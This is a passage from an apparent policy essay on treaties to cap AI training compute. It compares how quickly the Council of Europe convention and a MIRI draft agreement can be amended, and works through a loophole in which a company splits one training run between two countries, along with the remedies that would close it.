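Countries also differ in how they treat private companies. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take other appropriate measures. Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

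The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI and a global dialogue in which governments discuss policy, but neither can bind a government. The United States and China appear to have no treaty that limits AI development. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement and did not limit AI training.

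Proposals go much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. A much more detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they want governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their main limits are:

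- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training is prohibited.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer needs prior approval and may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²²**, no approval is needed.
- **Further training of an existing model** is prohibited above 10²³ operations.
- **Groups of chips** more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have to be in declared and monitored facilities.

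The proposed treaty's ban would start at a tenth of the computation that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### How long a repair would take under each text

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states, must approve any amendment to the Council's AI convention. Every party must then accept the amendment, which enters into force on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) justifies unanimity as a way to give all parties an equal say and keep the convention uniform. It says the procedure is meant mainly for minor technical changes.

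Even minor changes could take a very long time. After eight years, the MLI was in force for 90% of its first-day signatories. If each party to the convention independently had a 90% chance of accepting an amendment within eight years, the chance that all of them would accept it in that time would be just under 60% with five parties and about 10% with 21.

The explanatory report recommends making major changes through a protocol, which governments would have to ratify. Removing the research exemption would probably count as a major change. On the typical path estimated earlier, a protocol would take about four years to go from an agreed text to wide coverage.

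The conference of the parties can act faster by recommending an interpretation. For example, it could recommend that a model counts as "available for use" once a company's own staff rely on it. Parties should consider such a recommendation in good faith, but it does not bind them.

The MIRI draft gives the power to amend the agreement to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general would manage the details.

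| Route | Who has to agree | Likely time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convention: amendment | The Committee of Ministers and every party | Years, possibly decades |
| Convention: protocol | Each government that is to be bound | About 4 years from the agreed text |
| Convention: interpretation | The conference of the parties | Months, but not binding |
| MIRI draft: amendment | The United States and China | Days, if both want it |
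| MIRI draft: technical change | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it | Days or weeks |
| MIRI draft: emergency change | The director-general | The same day, for 30 days |

The times for the MIRI draft assume that both governments want the repair. A government that benefits from the gap can keep it open for as long as it likes.

### A training run split between two countries

Suppose a treaty requires each member to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations in its territory. A company wants to train a model with 20 billion adjustable values on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit.

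The company trains the model on half of the data in country A, then copies the model to country B and finishes training there. Each half takes 6 × 10²³ operations, so neither country sees a violation. The half-trained model and the extra data needed to resume training take up only a few hundred gigabytes, so they are easy to move. By splitting training across ten member countries, the company could use almost ten times the limit.

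The fix could be a single sentence stating that all training of the same model counts together, wherever it takes place. In the table, we assume that the first split run ends on 1 January 2030 and that officials notice it a year later.

| Step | Full ratification | Tacit acceptance | Existing purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials notice | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2031 |
| Governments order a fix | 1 January 2032 | not needed | not needed |
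| Governments agree on the text | 1 January 2034 | 1 January 2032 | not needed |
| First legal effect | 1 January 2036 | 1 July 2033 | 1 July 2031 |
| Most of the activity covered | 1 January 2038 | 1 July 2033 | uncertain |
| Time from the first split run to first effect | 6 years | 3½ years | 1½ years |

The first column uses the typical path. For tacit acceptance, which binds every member that does not object in time, the table allows a year to adopt the change and 18 months for it to take effect, as in the faster shipping cases. If two members object, the company can still split its next run between them.

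In the last column, the treaty already prohibits splitting a run to stay under the limit, and officials need six months to investigate and issue an order. The order covers only one company, though it may deter others. If the company appeals and the case takes as long as *Aiken*, the court will rule around May 2037, so it matters greatly whether the order applies during the appeal.

Counting the halves together would not help for long if the limit stayed at 10²⁴. If the computation needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model would fit under the limit without splitting after about two months. The governments would therefore have to lower the limit as well as change the definition.

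The MIRI draft prohibits the simple version of this scheme. If the second half belongs to the same training run, the total exceeds the limit of 10²⁴. If it counts as further training of an existing model, it is six times the limit of 10²³. The company could instead divide the second half into seven smaller runs, each below 10²³, and the draft does not specify whether these should be added together. But every run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can examine the code and data.

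The company would have to split the run into at least 120 parts to avoid the inspectors. Each part would take about a week on the largest group of chips allowed outside monitored facilities, so the whole run would take more than two years. If the company connected several groups to go faster, they would form a single larger group, which has to be monitored. The approval requirement therefore covers a gap in the numerical limits, and it lets officials notice the split before the model is finished.

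### Putting the limits in an annex

Treaties often put lasting obligations in the main text and technical details in an annex that governments can change more easily. Scher and colleagues put their numbers in the main text to make the draft concrete, but they expect a real treaty to leave many details to annexes. The technical body in their draft could change the limits whether they were in the main text or an annex.

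An annex helps only if it contains the provisions that may need changing, which in the example include the definition of a training run. If governments could change only the threshold, they might lower it to 5 × 10²³ to catch each half, and the company would then divide the run among three countries.

The main objection is that states will not agree in advance to limits they have not seen. Lowering a ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations would extend a rule for large developers to a week's work on 16 chips. The fight over the shipping charge is probably a better guide to how governments would react than the less costly changes most fast procedures have made.

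A treaty could reduce this fear by limiting how much members can change the annex without a new ratification. For example, it might let them lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten every two years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the threshold has to fall ninefold in two years to keep up, so this allowance would be just enough. It would be too small if the faster estimates of progress are right.

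### Who may change the annex

A repair can be faster when fewer governments have to agree. Scher and colleagues keep the number small for this reason, and because the United States and China lead in AI. But an amendment would bind all the other members as soon as those two agreed. The others could only make recommendations, which the council could ignore. A country such as India or Japan would be giving two rivals control over its AI industry, and might prefer to stay out.

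A two-thirds vote of all members would be fairer to countries other than the United States and China. However, either power could lose a vote on its most important technology, and a treaty that lacked either one would miss much of the world's AI activity. The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities among developing and developed countries. A similar compromise for AI might be a two-thirds vote that must include both leading powers. This would give other countries a say, but it would add ways to block a change.

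Members could also make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it, because a limit that is too high for a year may do more harm than one that is too low. The case for this depends on how dangerous the models are. If the body sets limits too low and cannot easily raise them, researchers and patients may lose useful technology.

Critics may worry that a standing body will serve particular interests instead of the treaty's purpose. In the MIRI draft, the council appoints the director-general for four years, can dismiss them at any time, and funds the organisation. These powers protect against an official who exceeds their authority, but give the organisation little independence from the US and Chinese governments.

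Companies could gain influence too, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A regulator would have to hire from this small group, and many of its staff might hope to return to those companies. It would help to have rules on where staff can work after they leave, and to publish the reasons for decisions. Members should also be able to propose changes directly, since a regulator under the companies' influence would probably do its harm by failing to propose any.

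### A purpose test beside the numbers

A treaty could adapt the principal purpose test from tax law. It might require members to treat several training runs as one if it is reasonable to conclude that avoiding a limit was one of the main reasons for separating them. This would cover the split between A and B, as well as splits by time, company or a method nobody has thought of yet.

Counting all of a model's training together would be simpler, but it would also affect people who are not trying to avoid the limit. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and had publicly released the weights of many. If all training counted together, a hobbyist who made a slight adjustment to one of these models would immediately exceed the limit. The draft avoids this with a separate allowance for further training,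 but that allowance creates the loophole involving the seven smaller runs. A purpose test can distinguish the hobbyist from a company that is trying to avoid the limit.

The MIRI draft already includes several narrower tests of this kind. Members may not split groups of chips to get below the monitoring limit, or move chips between sites to defeat monitoring. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds.

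But governments could abuse a vague test. In a tax dispute, the worst outcome for a company is usually a large bill. The MIRI draft allows members to use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force in response to violations aimed at superintelligence. It also presumes that unauthorised development above its limits has that aim. A disagreement about whether two training runs are really one could therefore give a government a pretext to attack a rival's data centre.

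Attaching a modest consequence to the purpose test would be safer. If officials concluded that a company had split a run to avoid the limit, the parts would count together and the company would have to stop until it got approval. An independent panel could hear appeals within a fixed time. The MIRI draft sets quick deadlines for clarifying a concern, giving the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. But if the explanation does not settle the matter, the decision goes to the council, where the United States or China would have a vote even when it is the accused state.

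A company will also have explanations ready for its move to B, such as cheaper electricity, and these may be true. Officials would need access to its planning records to judge whether the limit was also a main reason.

### A default for what the list leaves out

Most rules permit whatever they do not prohibit, so anyone who invents a new method can use it until governments react. The MIRI draft reverses this for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which may use only techniques on an approved list. A developer that invents a new method must therefore wait for the technical body to approve it before using it in these runs.

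This is the most effective protection against unknown loopholes, but it also has some of the largest drawbacks. Useful methods, including new ways of making models safer, would have to wait for approval. Officials might approve too little, since people would blame them for accidents but not for missed discoveries. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the default applies only to a few large projects. The draft leaves developers free to choose how they train models below 10²² operations.

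A broad default also needs a precise scope. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too wide and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to develop kinds of AI it didn't cover.

Exceptions can reopen the gap, because the draft lets the technical body exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations. A company could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, much as a conduit company presents itself as a real business. The body would have to test what the finished model can do rather than rely on the application form.

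### Temporary measures while a change is pending

In the split-training example, even tacit acceptance leaves the gap open for two and a half years after officials notice it. A temporary measure could close it in the meantime. If waiting would create a security risk, the MIRI draft allows the director-general to immediately change the computation thresholds, the size of the chip groups that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change ends after 30 days unless the council approves it.

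In the example, the measure would start on 1 January 2031 and expire at the end of the month. Thirty days is a short time for governments to understand a technical problem and consult their experts. The Executive Council of the chemical weapons treaty took three times as long just to recommend listing Novichok agents. A member that wanted to keep the gap open would only need to delay until the measure expired.

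A longer period, or a measure that lasts until the council votes it down, would prevent this. But either would let one official impose costly restrictions on a whole industry without any government's approval. Speed also causes mistakes, as with the American letter to Anthropic in June 2026. A reasonable compromise might be a 90-day period, one possible renewal by majority vote, and a duty to ask the affected companies within the first week whether they can comply.

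The emergency power also has to cover key definitions. The MIRI draft lists three subjects for emergency changes, and the definition of a training run is not among them. The director-general could lower the threshold at once, but might have to use the ordinary procedure to count the two halves of a split training run together.

### Opting out and leaving

A member that can opt out of a repair can offer itself as the next country B. The Council of Europe's convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government cannot control some regional matters. This is much stricter than the MLI, which let countries refuse many provisions. But the convention's broad exemptions and the choice it gives governments on private companies give them much of the freedom that reservations would have.

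Strict terms may discourage countries from joining. The convention's slow ratification is consistent with this but does not prove it, because governments may also be busy or see little benefit in a treaty that leaves most decisions to them.

Governments can also avoid a repair by leaving the treaty. A party to the convention can leave at the start of the month after a three-month notice period. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and lets a country leave only if its supreme interests face an extraordinary threat. The country would first have to give up its monitored chips or make them permanently unusable.

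A powerful state probably would not hand over its chips when leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as a switch that lets each side disable the other's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

The draft is more likely than a tax treaty to make membership attractive, because members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Tax treaties offer no comparable benefit, and a conduit country can profit from staying outside a repair. The chip incentive would weaken if countries outside the treaty learned to make good chips themselves.

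### Searching the draft with AI

Negotiators can search for loopholes most easily before governments sign. They can have a model review the text for flaws, as in Sadler and Sherburn's test, or have it pursue a goal within the rules, as in the test by Liu and colleagues. A treaty needs both kinds of search, because a review may catch a broken definition, while a model pursuing a goal may combine clauses that look harmless separately.

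The search should include the members' domestic laws, since the split between A and B appears only when somebody reads both countries' rules. It should also cover inspection and enforcement procedures. Sadler and Sherburn mention that New Zealand discovered in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments. A similar mistake in a treaty could leave its inspectors without legal authority, even if its thresholds were all sound.

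Negotiators also need to know how many flaws a search has missed. Sadler and Sherburn suggest that future tests could use a newly written bill with planted flaws, and the same technique could measure how much a search of a real treaty misses. Suppose lawyers secretly add 20 flaws to a copy of the draft, and the search finds 15 of them, plus 30 real flaws that nobody knew about.

1. The search found 15 of the 20 planted flaws, or 75%.
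2. If it is equally good at finding real ones, the draft had about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40.
3. About ten real flaws therefore remain.

The estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted flaws. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real flaws undetected. The estimate of remaining flaws will also be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, as they may well be.

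People still have to check the results. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, about 13% of the distinct strategies for real regulations matched no known fix, as did about a third of those for the planted and fictional settings. Some of these may be new loopholes and others mistakes. A new treaty has no list of known fixes, so people would have to check every finding.

Negotiators should also use several methods to search for loopholes. The untrained model in SocioHack found about 43% of the historical loopholes when it saw each new patch, compared with 54% when it wrote all its plans in one batch. Patches can apparently distract a model from other gaps, so negotiators should keep searching the latest draft but also run fresh searches that start from the treaty's purpose.

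After signature, the technical body could repeat the search whenever a much better model appears, and at least every six months. The MIRI draft schedules a conference to review the whole treaty every three years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for the same capability falls 27-fold between conferences. The draft partly compensates by letting the technical body test new models and propose changes to the limits at any time, but it does not require anyone to search the wording for loopholes.

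Publishing the findings would help people avoid the rules, at least until governments close the gaps. But if the findings stay secret, outside researchers cannot check the work, and a member could quietly use what it learned. The same problem arises with software flaws, and researchers often give the company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it.

A treaty body could do the same if it can repair loopholes quickly. With an emergency power, it could close a loophole on the day it informs the members and publish the finding a few months later. If every repair needed ratification, dozens of governments would have to keep the finding secret for years, which is hardly realistic. A fast repair procedure therefore makes it much safer to search openly for loopholes.

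### Whether verification matters more than wording

A company that can hide a training run does not need a loophole. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Under their assumptions about speed, 1,000 chips could complete each half of the split run in about a week. The same chips could complete the whole run in one place in two weeks, so the company would not need to use country B.

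If a government is willing to cheat, verification clearly matters more than wording. The draft is weak here too. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblower protections to make up for this.

But most large companies try to stay within the law, and they are the ones that search for loopholes. Inspectors who find two half-runs also need a clear text to judge whether these violate the treaty. A register of all large training runs, in turn, gives officials the information to enforce a purpose test. If negotiators have limited time, they should probably spend it on a common register before they refine the definition of a training run. With a register, officials in A and B could discover the split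 while the second half was still running.

### Where the tax comparison breaks down

An AI agreement could be easier to repair than the tax treaty network. A single AI treaty would not have to be agreed one pair of countries at a time, and it could cover most large training runs once the United States, China and a few others were bound by it. The few companies that can afford such runs depend on chips from a handful of factories, so officials could watch each project, whereas no tax authority can watch every cross-border payment.

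Because the stakes are higher, governments that fear a catastrophe may act much faster than they did against treaty shopping, but they may also be less willing to give up control of a technology that affects their military power. India could tolerate the Mauritius route for years because it lost only revenue. A government that suspects its rival of using a loophole to get ahead in AI might abandon the treaty instead of waiting for a repair.

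The most important difference from tax avoidance is that some harm from AI may be irreversible. If a court rules against a conduit company after ten years, the authorities may still be able to collect the tax with interest. But once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, other people will keep copies whatever a court decides. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction. Many experts consider that much less likely, but a published model would be hard to recover even if those experts are right.

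This makes the average repair time a less useful measure than it is for tax. Suppose that each year a loophole stays open, there is a 1% chance that somebody uses it to cause irreversible harm. The risk is 7.7% over a typical repair of eight years and 0.5% over a repair of six months. When a loophole could cause such harm, governments have good reason to accept the drawbacks of prior approval and emergency powers, which would be excessive for a tax on interest.
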